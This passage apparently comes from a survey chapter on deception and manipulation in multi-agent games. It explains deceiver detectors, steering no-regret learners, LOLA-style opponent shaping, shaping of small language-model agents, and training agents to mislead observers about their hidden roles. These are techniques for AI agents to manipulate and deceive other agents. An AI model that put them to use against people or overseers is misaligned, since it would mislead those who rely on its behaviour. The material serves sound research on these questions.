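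Frequencies are also of little use for checking a type whose offers depend on earlier refusals. For such types, the victim simulates 200 sequences of actions and compresses each with gzip, a standard compression program that shrinks repetitive sequences more than varied ones. The victim then compresses the sequence it has seen and checks whether the result falls between the $\delta$ and $1-\delta$ percentiles of the simulated results. A sender that repeatedly offers 0.1 produces a sequence that compresses too well to look random. A larger $\delta$ makes this test stricter but makes the frequency test more lenient.

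In the second check, the victim simulates its total reward against each type and tests whether its actual total lies between the $\omega$ and $1-\omega$ percentiles of the simulated totals. This makes sense because a deceiver in a competitive game usually gains by leaving the victim with less reward than it expects.

For example, suppose $\omega=0.1$ and the receiver accepts everything. About 95% of threshold senders' opening offers are 0.2 or less, so an opening offer of 0.5 is above their 90th percentile and rules out both threshold senders. Two offers of 0.1 then bring the receiver's total to 0.7. This is below 0.8, the 10th percentile for the total of three random offers, so it rules out the random sender too, and the sender matches nothing on the list.

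A type must pass both checks to stay on the list, and one that fails can't return:

$$f_t(\theta)=f_{t-1}(\theta)\wedge Z^1_t(\theta)\wedge Z^2_t(\theta).$$

Here $Z^1$ and $Z^2$ are the results of the checks on actions and reward, and $\wedge$ means "and". The alarm goes off when no type is left.

In the ultimatum game, the reward check was generally more likely than the action check to set off the alarm first. The action check mattered more in early rounds against low-threshold deceivers, and when the range of acceptable rewards was wide.

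### Responding to the alarm

Once the alarm goes off, the victim stops using its models of the opponent and switches to what Alon and colleagues call an out-of-belief policy. In a zero-sum game, this is minimax play.

They tested this on a 12-round version of the third pair of tables from the discussion of partial revelation:

$$G_1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0&2\\4&0&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad G_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&4&-2\\0&4&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

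The row player may know which table is in play, the column player does not, and neither sees any payoffs until the end. Suppose the row player knows that the table is $G_1$. At depth −1, it assumes that the column player chooses at random, so it prefers the top row, where its payoff would average 2, to the bottom row, where it would average 2/3. A depth-0 column player therefore takes the top row as a sign of $G_1$ and responds with the middle column, which gives a payoff of 0.

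A depth-1 row player exploits this by opening with the bottom row. The column player concludes that the table is $G_2$ and picks the left column, which gives the row player a reward of 4. The average gap between the two players' rewards was 7 points, close to the maximum of 8.

A depth-2 column player detects the trick. It picks the right column while the row player is still on the bottom row, so the row player loses 2 each time. The row player can't interpret this as counter-deception and attributes it to random error.

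With the detector, the row player notices that these choices don't fit any column player it knows. It can't see its rewards, so it relies on the frequency test alone. It then switches to the top row, which has the better worst case. The column player's best reply is the middle column, so both get 0. By this point the column player has identified the table, so 0 is also the most the row player can guarantee itself.

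Minimax play doesn't help the receiver in the ultimatum game. The sender can always offer 0, so no policy guarantees the receiver anything. Alon and colleagues instead use permanent retaliation, known as a grim trigger. After the alarm, the receiver refuses every offer for the rest of the game. This costs the receiver money too, but it is meant to deter a sender that reasons more deeply and can foresee it.

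### When the opponent really is random

Alon and colleagues tried five values of $\delta$ and five of $\omega$ in the ultimatum game. They simulated each of the 25 combinations 50 times with different random seeds, although the caption of the results figure gives the number of simulations as 20. The table summarises the receiver's average reward per round, using numbers from the journal version.

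| Sender | Benchmark | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5 | About 0.4 at lenient settings, and little or nothing at strict ones |
| Deceiver with threshold 0.1 | 0.1 | Above 0.1 at most settings, and about 0.2 at the best |
| Deceiver with threshold 0.5 | 0.1 | Above 0.1 only when $\delta$ and $\omega$ are both 0.1 |

The benchmark is what the receiver expects from a random sender, and what *ℵ-IPOMDP* calls the "sucker payoff" from a deceiver.

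The detector often mistook random senders for deceivers. The probability of a false alarm during the game was below 0.5 when both parameters were 0.1 and rose to almost 1 when both were high. The journal version acknowledges that the mechanism is too aggressive.

The percentiles largely explain this. With $\omega=0.1$, the reward check accepts roughly the middle 80% of totals that a random sender would produce, so it can reject up to a fifth of genuine random senders in a single round. After three offers, for instance, 18% of them have given the receiver less than 0.8 or more than 2.2. The receiver repeats the check every round, applies a second one as well, and never restores a type that has failed. At 0.3 the accepted range shrinks to the middle 40%. (One sentence in the paper describes a small $\omega$ as narrowing the range, but its algorithm and false-alarm results imply the opposite.)

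The detector's value therefore depends on how common deceivers are. Suppose that, with lenient settings, the receiver loses about 0.1 a round against random senders and gains about 0.1 a round against deceivers with the lower threshold. It should then use the detector only if it meets such deceivers more often than random senders. The grid didn't include genuine threshold senders, so it doesn't show how often the detector would punish them by mistake.

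The reward check also reacts when the receiver gets more than expected, so an unusually generous sender could trigger permanent retaliation. Alon and colleagues note that one could set the check to react only to low rewards. But a generous opponent might be preparing a later betrayal, and ignoring the surprise would then be a mistake.

The same problem arises whenever the receiver's models are wrong for an innocent reason, such as inaccurate priors or an opponent that makes more random errors than expected, because the detector treats a mismatch as a difference in depth of reasoning. Alon and colleagues suggest that such oversensitive detection might help explain paranoia without the assumption that paranoid people reason too deeply about others. They also propose replacing the yes-or-no result with a degree of confidence, so that weak evidence needn't cause a complete break.

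### A deceiver that knows about the detector

The deceiver in these simulations knows exactly how the detector works and plans around it. It still poses as random, but it varies its offers so that they don't compress too well and makes some higher offers to keep the receiver's total within range. *ℵ-IPOMDP* cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

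The deceiver must give up some of its payoff to evade the detector. Twelve random offers total 6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. With $\omega=0.1$, a receiver that accepts everything must receive at least about 4.6 in total, or an average of 0.38 a round, to stay within range. A deceiver that avoids the alarm for the whole game must therefore offer far more on average than the sucker payoff of 0.1.

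At that required average, a sender with a threshold of 0.1 still gains about 0.52 a round, while one with a threshold of 0.5 gains only 0.12. At $\omega=0.3$ the required average rises to about 0.45, and the higher-threshold sender's gain falls to 0.05. This helps explain why that sender would play only at lenient settings. The lower-threshold sender kept up its pretence until the required offers were no longer worthwhile, then triggered the alarm. Both players got nothing after that, so the receiver's best average was only about 0.2.

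With $\delta=0.1$ and $\omega=0.3$, the detector reduced the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's by more than 40%. But a fairer ratio doesn't always leave the receiver better off, because both totals can fall. At some settings, the receiver's reward against the lower-threshold deceiver was less than half what it would have been without the detector. The 2024 version describes the outcome as "more equitable (if potentially less lucrative)", while the journal version leaves out the qualification.

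The threat to retaliate must also be credible. Suppose the alarm goes off with six rounds left and the sender would continue to offer 0.1. If the receiver refuses all six offers, it loses 0.6 and the sender loses 5.4. The sender loses more, but at that point the receiver would still do better to accept. If the sender expects the receiver to reconsider, the threat won't deter it from manipulating the receiver.

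Alon and colleagues avoid this difficulty by building retaliation into the receiver's policy and letting the sender simulate that policy, so the sender knows that the receiver won't relent. A less informed sender might not know that the detector exists, and then the alarm would cost both sides money without deterring anything. If the players could talk, the receiver could give a warning first, but that requires a different model.

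Retaliation also deters less towards the end of a game of known length. In a 12-round game, a sender can behave acceptably for 11 rounds and then make a very low offer in the last, when the receiver can refuse only that offer. Alon and colleagues say that the framework should also guard against last-minute betrayal.

The receiver could instead try to reason more deeply once it notices a mismatch, but this could lead to a resource-intensive arms race. It could also probe an opponent it suspects, as some security systems do to confirm a user's identity. The detector only observes what the opponent chooses to do, so a deceiver that imitated a known type closely enough would never trigger it.

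The evidence comes entirely from simulations of two small games, each with 12 rounds and two players, one of whom reasons one level deeper than the other. In the ultimatum game, the receiver knows every genuine type and exactly how noisy each type's choices are. Alon and colleagues expect the detector to work similarly in that game against senders of depth 2 or more, but they haven't tested this.

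They also suggest applying a similar detector to language models, to catch replies that are unexpected in context. The receiver in the ultimatum game can simulate 200 games against each of three known senders, but for a language model, someone would first have to specify what normal output looks like across a vast range of conversations. Even in the game, with only 11 possible offers, the detector often mistook an honest sender for a deceiver.

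## Steering an opponent that learns

Many agents don't model their opponents. They track how well each of their own actions has worked and favour the most successful ones. A guard that learns this way has no belief about the intruder's objective, so the intruder can't give it a false one. The intruder can still choose actions that influence what the guard learns, as in the earlier example of the siren. It doesn't need to imitate another objective, as a follower does when misleading a learning leader.

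### Regret and swap regret

The usual measure of such a learner is its regret. If the opponent takes action $a_t$ in round $t$, the learner takes $b_t$, and $u_L$ is the learner's payoff, then its regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\max_{b}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_L(a_t,b)-u_L(a_t,b_t)\big].$$

Regret compares the learner's total payoff with that of the best single action in hindsight, against the same moves by the opponent. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. A well-known example is multiplicative weights, which plays each action with probability proportional to an exponential function of its total past payoff.

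Swap regret is more demanding. It lets the comparison replace each action by a different one, so that every "left" becomes "right" and every "wait" becomes "left", for example:

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_L(a_t,\pi(b_t))-u_L(a_t,b_t)\big],$$

where $\pi$ here assigns a replacement to each action.

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked how much an opponent, the optimiser, can gain from a no-regret learner. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value $V$, the most the optimiser could earn per round as a leader who announces a fixed mixture of actions.

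| Learner or game | Optimiser's long-run average per round |
|---|---|
| Any no-regret learner without weakly dominated actions | Can get as close to $V$ as it likes |
| No-regret learner in a zero-sum game | No more than $V$ |
| No-regret learner with only two actions | No more than $V$ |
| Learner with no swap regret | No more than $V$ |
| Mean-based learner with three or more actions | More than $V$ in some games |

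A mean-based learner rarely plays an action whose total payoff has fallen well behind another's. Multiplicative weights and several other popular methods are mean-based. The limit for two actions follows from the limit for swap regret, because a no-regret learner with only two actions also has no swap regret. Its swap regret is at most the sum of its regrets against always playing each action.

### A game in which steering pays

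Deng, Schneider and Sivan prove the claim in the last row of the table with a small game. In this game, the optimiser picks the row, and its payoff comes first in each cell. The 0.01 stands for any small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser would like to play Bottom against Right, but it can't bring this about by announcing a mixture. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the optimiser loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, its average payoff against Right is at most 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

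Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds and the learner always picks the action that would have earned the most so far. The optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The table shows the total each of the learner's actions would have earned.

| After round | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | −500 | 0 |
| 505 | 0 | −495 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −495 | 0 | 0 |

The learner plays Left until about round 505 and then Right until the end. It never plays Middle, because Middle's total payoff takes the whole second half to recover from its losses in the first. The optimiser earns 0 a round before the switch and 2 a round after it, or about 990 in total. Real mean-based learners switch less sharply, but in long games the optimiser's average payoff still approaches 1 a round.

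The learner's total is about 0. It would also have scored 0 by playing Middle or Right throughout, so its regret is about 0. But in nearly 500 rounds it played Right when Middle would have scored 1 more, so its swap regret is nearly 500. A learner with no swap regret would have had to correct this, which is why the optimiser can't exploit such a learner.

This manipulates the learner without deceiving it, since the learner's record of its payoffs is accurate. The optimiser can also use that record to plan, by treating the learner's totals as part of the state of the environment, as Ornik and Topcu's robbers did with the police's guess.

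Finding the best plan can be computationally hard, even for an optimiser that knows both players' payoffs and the learner's exact rule. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always come within a certain fixed loss per round of the best sequence of actions. This holds for a broad range of mean-based learners, even if the optimiser may randomise in every round. But the result is worst-case and concerns only optimal steering, so an optimiser may still steer a learner with a plan that is easy to compute, such as switching from Top to Bottom.

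### What is left in a zero-sum game

In a zero-sum game, whatever the optimiser earns above the minimax value is a loss to the learner, so the learner's regret limits how much extra the optimiser can earn. The optimiser can still make gains that grow more slowly than $T$. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) illustrates this with a goalkeeper who uses multiplicative weights to decide which way to dive.

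Suppose a goal is worth 1 to the kicker and a save −1, and the goalkeeper's learning rate is $\eta=0.01$. At first he dives each way half the time. After one kick to the left, diving left has a total of 1 and diving right a total of −1, so he dives left with probability

$$\frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}}\approx0.505.$$

The kicker now goes right and earns 0.01 on average. This makes the totals level again, so she can repeat the process. Over 10,000 kicks she gains about 50, compared with a minimax value of 0. With a learning rate of $1/\sqrt T$, as here, her total gain grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$, so her gain per kick becomes negligible as $T$ grows.

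Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that errors in the goalkeeper's records needn't protect him. If the learning rate falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$ and the errors average zero with finite variance, an optimiser can still gain on the order of $\sqrt T$ without ever seeing the errors. The optimiser must know the learner's rule and long-run average response, and that response must be exploitable.

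### Shaping the next update

Agents in larger games usually adjust the parameters of a neural network instead of keeping a total for each action. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be two agents' parameters, and $V^1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ and $V^2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ their expected returns. A naive learner treats the other agent as fixed and moves its own parameters in the direction that raises its return fastest.

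Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method, LOLA, that takes the opponent's next step into account. A LOLA agent maximises $V^1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)$, where

$$\Delta\theta_2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V^2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

is the step it expects a naive opponent to take. That step depends on $\theta_1$, because the agent's behaviour affects what the opponent finds profitable. With step size $\delta$, the resulting update is

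$$\theta_1\leftarrow\theta_1+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V^1+\delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2}V^1\big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V^2.$$

The last term combines how much the agent would gain from a change in the opponent's parameters with how much the agent can influence that change.

For example, an employer pays a worker $x$ for each unit of help and receives $y$ units, each worth 2. The employer's return is $(2-x)y$, and the worker's is $xy$ minus a cost of effort that depends only on $y$. At $x=0.5$ and $y=1$, the employer's gradient with respect to $x$ is −1, so a naive employer cuts the pay. A LOLA employer also considers that raising $x$ makes the worker's next step in $y$ larger, and that each extra unit of help is worth 1.5 after wages. If the worker's learning rate is $\eta$, the LOLA employer's gradient is $-1+1.5\eta$. When $\eta=1$, this equals 0.5 and the employer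 raises the pay.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 a round and mutual defection −2. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 0, and the cooperator gets −3. Two naive learners averaged −1.98, whereas two LOLA learners averaged −1.06 and mostly learned tit-for-tat. Against a naive learner, a LOLA learner averaged −1.28 and its opponent −1.54. Both did better than a pair of naive learners, so shaping can benefit the agent being shaped.

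Foerster and colleagues also tried an agent that assumes its opponent uses LOLA and tries to shape that opponent's learning. It averaged −1.17 against a LOLA learner, worse than the −1.04 a second LOLA learner got. The test covered only gradient-based methods, and they expected that other kinds of search might exploit LOLA.

### What LOLA has to know

The LOLA update requires knowing the opponent's parameters, learning rate and return $V^2$. Foerster and colleagues relaxed only the first requirement, by estimating the parameters from the opponent's actions. They tested this in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue player each get 1 point for taking any coin but lose 2 when the other takes a coin of their colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were of their own colour when they knew each other's parameters, compared with about 60% when they estimated them.

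$V^2$ is harder to obtain because it depends on the opponent's objective. If a LOLA agent doesn't know that objective, it must infer it before it can calculate the opponent's anticipated step. The LOLA agent's own objective can stay hidden, since a naive learner doesn't try to infer other agents' objectives.

Researchers soon found other weaknesses and changed different parts of the method:

- *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) restored a term that Foerster and colleagues had dropped from the gradient. LOLA agents can otherwise push ahead on the assumption that the opponent will give way.
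- *COLA* (2022) addressed an inconsistency, which is that two LOLA agents each wrongly take the other for a naive learner.
- *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) made the result depend less on how the parameters represent a policy.
- *LOQA* (2024) dropped the opponent's gradient step and assumed that the opponent picks actions by a softmax over their estimated long-run values.

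Model-free opponent shaping, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, does not need a formula for how the opponent learns. The shaper plays many episodes against an opponent that updates between them, and treats the series as one long game. It learns by trial and error which early behaviour leads to higher rewards later. This avoids second derivatives and lets the shaper plan over many of the opponent's updates instead of one. However, the shaper needs a lot of practice against opponents that learn in a similar way to the one it will face.

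### Shaping language-model agents

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted this approach to language models, and they describe their study as the first of its kind. Both agents were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and chose each action by producing a single token. The naive learner received the rules and the result of the last round. It updated its parameters after every 20-round episode with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The shaper also received a count of all earlier outcomes and updated only after five episodes, so it could learn how its play changed the opponent. It had no access to the opponent's parameters.

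After training, each pair played 100 games. The table gives average payoffs per round.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent ended up cooperating with a shaper that almost always defected. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it again. In the stag hunt, where two hunters do best by pursuing a stag together but can each settle for a hare, the shaper led both players to the better outcome. A naive learner that received a summary of past play failed to shape its opponent, so extra information alone didn't produce these effects.

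The shaper could take almost 1 a round in matching pennies because its opponent was not a no-regret learner. No optimiser can take that much from a no-regret learner in a zero-sum game. Once play settled, both agents chose heads in about half the rounds and both chose tails in about half. Against the shaper's moves, always choosing heads would have earned the opponent an average of about 0 instead of a loss of nearly 1, so its regret was nearly 1 a round. The result therefore reflects the naive learner's weakness as much as the shaper's skill. The experiment also covers only one small model, in games with two actions and no conversation.

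### Paying an agent to mislead

An agent with a secret can also steer others' beliefs during a game, before anyone updates any parameters. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) introduces a game for studying this, Rescue the General. In the main version, four blue soldiers know which direction the general is in and have to drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier has to find and shoot him, and one green soldier earns points by cutting down trees. Players see only a few tiles around them, and only red can see which team anyone belongs to, so blue soldiers don't know whom to trust.

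Their method, Bayesian belief manipulation, pays an agent for actions that make others doubt its true role. Suppose the agent has role $z^*$ and takes action $a$. Let $P(z)$ be the probability that an observer gives to role $z$, and $\pi_z(a\mid h)$ the probability that a player with that role would take the action. Here $h$ is what the agent thinks the observer believes the agent has seen. The Bayes factor is

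$$\rho=\frac{\pi_{z^*}(a\mid h)}{\sum_z\pi_z(a\mid h)\,P(z)}.$$

Bayes' rule multiplies the observer's belief in the true role by $\rho$. The agent receives a bonus of $-\log\rho$, which is positive when the action lowers that belief and negative when the action raises it.

Say an observer gives a red soldier probabilities of 0.2 for red, 0.2 for green and 0.6 for blue. The soldier walks towards some trees, which it expects the observer to associate with red 10% of the time, green 80% and blue 10%. Then

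$$\rho=\frac{0.1}{0.1\times0.2+0.8\times0.2+0.1\times0.6}=\frac{0.1}{0.24}\approx0.42.$$

The belief in "red" falls from 0.2 to 0.083, and the soldier gets a bonus of 0.88. If red and blue soldiers are both likely to walk towards the general, doing so would reveal much less than shooting at him. The value of $h$ matters too, because a shot to the east reveals nothing if the observer doesn't know that the general is there.

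If the observer follows Bayes' rule throughout, $\rho$ is the new belief in the true role divided by the old one. Ignoring discounting, the bonuses over a whole game therefore add up to

$$\log\frac{\text{belief in the true role at the start}}{\text{belief in the true role at the end}}.$$

The agent earns this amount whether or not the observer's mistake helps it win.

Aitchison and colleagues trained four groups of players with the bonus for red and four without it. Blue players gave others' true roles an average probability of 0.617 when red had the bonus and 0.707 when red did not. They calculate that a blue player could score 0.659 using only the number of soldiers on each team. The 95% margins on the two averages are 0.08 and 0.07, so it is uncertain whether the deception made blue players less accurate than they would have been using those numbers alone.

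With the bonus, red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21. Red loses 10 points for a rescue, gains 10 for shooting the general and gains 5 if time runs out, so these averages imply that it avoided defeat in roughly 14–19% of games with the bonus and 6–9% without it. Although red misled the blue team more often, it won only a few more games.

### Letting the task set the direction

Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) removed the bonus in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*. Their method, D-BOS, learns how others' beliefs affect the agent's ordinary reward and then steers those beliefs in whichever direction increases that reward.

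It starts by rewriting Bayes' rule. Let $\mathbf b_t$ be an observer's list of probabilities for the agent's possible roles, and let $\boldsymbol\ell_t$ list the logarithm of the probability of the agent's action under each role. Then

$$\mathbf b_{t+1}=\mathrm{softmax}(\boldsymbol\ell_t+\log\mathbf b_t).$$

Adding the logarithms multiplies the probabilities, and softmax rescales them to sum to 1, as before. Applying the rule $k$ times gives

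$$\mathbf b_{t+k}=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\log\mathbf b_t+\sum_{s=t}^{t+k-1}\boldsymbol\ell_s\Big).$$

In the earlier yard example, three steps towards A add $3\ln(0.8/0.3)\approx2.94$ to the log-odds on A, which again raises a belief of 0.5 to 0.95. In this form, the final belief is a smooth function of the agent's parameters, so the agent can calculate how a small change in its policy would alter that belief.

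A second network, the belief critic, learns to predict the agent's future reward from the agent's own observation and its estimate of every observer's belief. D-BOS adjusts the policy to raise the critic's prediction $k$ steps ahead, and adds this adjustment to the standard PPO update. If a spy tends to win when its opponents think it loyal, the adjustment makes it more likely to take actions that look loyal. An agent that tends to lose when an ally is unsure of its role becomes more likely to reveal that role to the ally.

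The agent has less influence over an observer that is already sure. Changing one entry of $\boldsymbol\ell_t$ changes the matching belief $b$ at a rate of $b(1-b)$, which is 0.25 at even odds but less than 0.05 at a belief of 0.95. The agent's prediction error can also grow as it looks further ahead. If its estimate of each log-probability is off by at most $\varepsilon$, its estimate of the observer's belief $k$ steps ahead can be off by up to $2k\varepsilon$, summed over the roles.

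### One gradient for parameters and beliefs

Sane and colleagues show that LOLA and D-BOS are two cases of the same calculation. Let $m_t$ be whatever the opponent carries from one step to the next and uses to choose its actions, and let $J_1$ be the agent's objective. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_{\theta_1}J_1(\theta_1,m_t)=\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial\theta_1}+\big(\nabla_{\theta_1}m_t\big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{m_t}J_1.$$

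In LOLA, $m_t$ is the opponent's parameters, which change by a gradient step, while in D-BOS it is the opponent's belief, which changes by Bayes' rule. Beliefs have the practical advantage of being small. With three roles, a belief consists of two independent numbers, while a neural network may have millions of parameters. Bayes' rule is also simple to differentiate, so D-BOS avoids LOLA's second derivatives.

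The comparison depends on the strong assumptions that the observer responds to the agent only through its belief about the agent's role, and that it updates this belief roughly by Bayes' rule. Sane and colleagues also use a single policy network for all players, with the role as an input. To predict how an observer will interpret an action, the agent uses this network to compute the action's probability under each role. The modelled observer therefore always knows the agent's current policy, including any changes the agent has just made. Real observers would have to discover those changes from experience.

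### Results in three games

Sane and colleagues compared D-BOS with plain PPO and with Bayesian belief manipulation (BBM) in three games. In Rescue the General, the agent played the red soldier. In Avalon, it played one of two spies who try to sabotage missions without letting the three loyal players vote them off. In a multi-agent version of the Coin Game, it played a red player, secretly altruistic or selfish, facing three blue players. The table gives means and standard errors.

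| Method | Rescue the General, win rate | Avalon, win rate | Coin Game, return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.101 ± 0.042 | 0.343 ± 0.032 | −4.960 ± 0.147 |
| BBM | 0.047 ± 0.011 | 0.243 ± 0.098 | −5.307 ± 0.285 |
| D-BOS, $k=1$ | 0.185 ± 0.073 | 0.363 ± 0.110 | −5.000 ± 0.251 |
| D-BOS, $k=3$ | 0.205 ± 0.138 | 0.423 ± 0.088 | −5.013 ± 0.195 |
| D-BOS, $k=5$ | 0.066 ± 0.016 | 0.413 ± 0.039 | −4.227 ± 0.848 |
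| D-BOS, $k=1$, separate estimates | – | 0.557 ± 0.048 | – |
| D-BOS, $k=3$, separate estimates | – | 0.507 ± 0.012 | – |

In the last two rows, the agent used another network to estimate what each observer thought the agent could see. In the other D-BOS rows, it used its own observation in place of these estimates.

Only the versions with separate estimates clearly beat PPO, and only in Avalon, where their advantages of 0.214 and 0.164 are about four and five times the standard error of the difference. The best win rate in Rescue the General is twice PPO's, but the difference is smaller than its standard error, as is the difference in the Coin Game. The results fit the idea that an agent observed by both allies and enemies has to track their beliefs separately.

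BBM did worse than PPO in all three games, though only by about one standard error each time. Sane and colleagues blame its short-sighted bonus, which they say makes agents so cautious that observers work out their role. The bonus applies to one step at a time, but an agent trained on it still maximises the total over the game. A more basic problem is that the agent is rewarded for keeping observers in doubt about its role even when that doubt doesn't help it win.

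The agents' opponents trained alongside them, so the win rates may not carry over to unfamiliar opponents. Sane and colleagues also left out LOLA and model-free shaping, which they considered too computationally demanding for these games.

### Deception without a reward for deceiving

Nothing in D-BOS's reward function refers to deception, but the guard's game shows why an agent may still learn to deceive. The guard locks the target it thinks the agent is more likely to enter, so rewarding the agent for entering the vault also rewards it for making the guard suspect the archive.

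It is less clear whether learners discover this by themselves. In Aitchison and colleagues' experiment, red players without the bonus did not learn to deceive, either because deception brought them little benefit or because it was hard to learn. Green players did learn to deceive, although they never received the bonus and were not in conflict with any other team. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red players had begun to pass themselves off as green, so green players had to stop looking green to avoid being shot by blue players.

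D-BOS makes the discovery easier by giving the agent information about how its actions affect beliefs and how much those beliefs are worth. Its higher win rates in Avalon suggest this helps, but Sane and colleagues compared wins and returns, not the observers' beliefs. A spy could also have won more often by coordinating better with its partner.

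## Playing safely against an opponent that cannot be identified

When the opponent fits no known type, Alon and colleagues' anomaly detector switches its player to a minimax policy. A player can also use a minimax policy from the start, without trying to infer the opponent's objective.

### The security value

A player's security value is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. The guard's losses depend on the intruder's target, so its guarantee has to cover every target as well:

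$$\max_{\pi_G}\;\min_{\theta}\;\min_{\pi_I}\;V_G^{\pi_I,\pi_G}(s_0;R_\theta).$$

Tossing a coin limits the guard's average loss to 0.45. The guard can do slightly better because the room beside the intruder's door is worth 0.9 to an intruder who wants it, while the far room is worth 0.81. Suppose the guard locks the nearer room with probability $q$. An intruder who wants that room averages $0.9(1-q)$, and one who wants the far room averages $0.81q$. These averages are equal, at about 0.426, when $q=10/19\approx0.526$. Any other $q$ gives one of the two intruders more, so the guard's security value is about −0.426.

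An intruder gains nothing from knowing this policy, since both doors are worth 0.426 to it and a feint doesn't help. But the policy also doesn't exploit a careless intruder. If the intruder always uses the door nearest its target, the guard could reduce the loss to 0 by locking the nearer room every time, whereas the security policy still loses 0.426.

Any policy between the two gives up some protection. At $q=0.8$, the guard loses 0.18 to the careless intruder and 0.648 to one that feints. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) measures this trade-off in matching pennies, where one player wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 if they differ. That player has a prediction of the opponent's coin and shows the predicted side with probability $(1+\lambda)/2$.

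| | Average payoff | Shortfall from the best possible payoff of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction is right | $\lambda$ | $1-\lambda$ |
| Prediction is wrong | $-\lambda$ | $1+\lambda$ |

The shortfalls add up to 2 for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and the paper proves that no strategy can make this total smaller. If the prediction is right more than half the time, trusting it gives a better result on average. But when the prediction comes from the opponent's own behaviour, a deceptive opponent can control how often it is right, so only $\lambda=0$ is safe.

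### When interests partly coincide

*Why you should minimax in two player zero sum games* gives an argument for the security policy. An opponent that correctly predicts a player's strategy and acts in its own interest can and will hold her to at most the minimax value. She can guarantee that value by playing minimax, so no other strategy will earn her more against such an opponent. The argument fails with more than two players, or when one player's gain isn't the other's loss. It also doesn't cover the careless intruder, who makes no predictions about the guard.

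Outside zero-sum games, the security policy guards against harmful play that the opponent may have no reason to choose. Suppose two hunters get 4 each if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0, and one who hunts hare gets 1 whatever the other does. The security policy is therefore to hunt hare, and the security value is 1. A hunter who follows this policy gives up 3 to guard against a partner who abandons the stag hunt, even though the partner would also lose 3 by doing so. Zhu and Lin reject minimax for their route planners because drivers on a shared road aren't purely competitors.

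*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) offers a less pessimistic rule. A player assumes that its opponent minimises the player's payoff with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise maximises its own. Hunting the stag is then worth $4(1-\varepsilon)$, which is more than hunting the hare is worth when $\varepsilon$ is below $\tfrac34$. The player has to choose $\varepsilon$, and an opponent that is hostile with a higher probability can do more damage than the rule allows for.

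### Guarding against some opponents, or most of them

A player can also prepare for the worst opponent in a limited set, called an uncertainty set. McMahan and colleagues consider sets of all mixtures of a few listed policies. In a one-step game, the player can find its best guarantee by solving the usual minimax linear program with the listed policies in place of the opponent's actions.

In their one-step game, the victim gets 1 for playing U against R or D against L, and 0 otherwise. It can guarantee itself an average of ½ by tossing a coin to choose between U and D. If it is sure that the attacker plays L at most 30% of the time, it can play U and guarantee itself an average of at least 0.7. But if it is wrong and the attacker always plays L, it gets nothing.

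*Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* describes how to build the set from observations so that it contains the opponent's actual strategy with high probability. The expected payoff then exceeds the minimax payoff with high probability. One test used a robot that learned to prepare its returns against human table-tennis players. Past behaviour is a sound basis for such a set only while the opponent keeps behaving the same way. A deceiver could play predictably until the set was small, then switch to a strategy outside it.

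The guard does not know which target an intruder wants, so it must choose between a policy that does well on average and one that limits its loss whatever the target. Suppose it thinks that 80% of intruders want the vault and the rest want the archive. If it always locks the vault, it loses nothing to the first group and 0.9 to the second, or 0.18 on average. The security policy loses 0.426 to both. Always locking the vault therefore remains better on average until about 47% of intruders want the archive, more than twice the guard's estimate of 20%, so a moderate error in the prior does little harm. However, the prior may become inaccurate if thieves interested in the archive learn that the guard always locks the vault and start coming more often.

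An ex-post equilibrium would avoid the choice. It is a set of policies that remains a Nash equilibrium whatever the hidden facts are, so no player would want to change policy on learning them. The guard's game has no such equilibrium, because each target calls for a different policy. In a robust-optimisation equilibrium, which Aghassi and Bertsimas proposed in 2006, each player need only do its best against the worst case in a known uncertainty set. McMahan and colleagues object that a player who knows nothing concrete about an opponent's rewards cannot specify that set.

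### Restricted Nash responses

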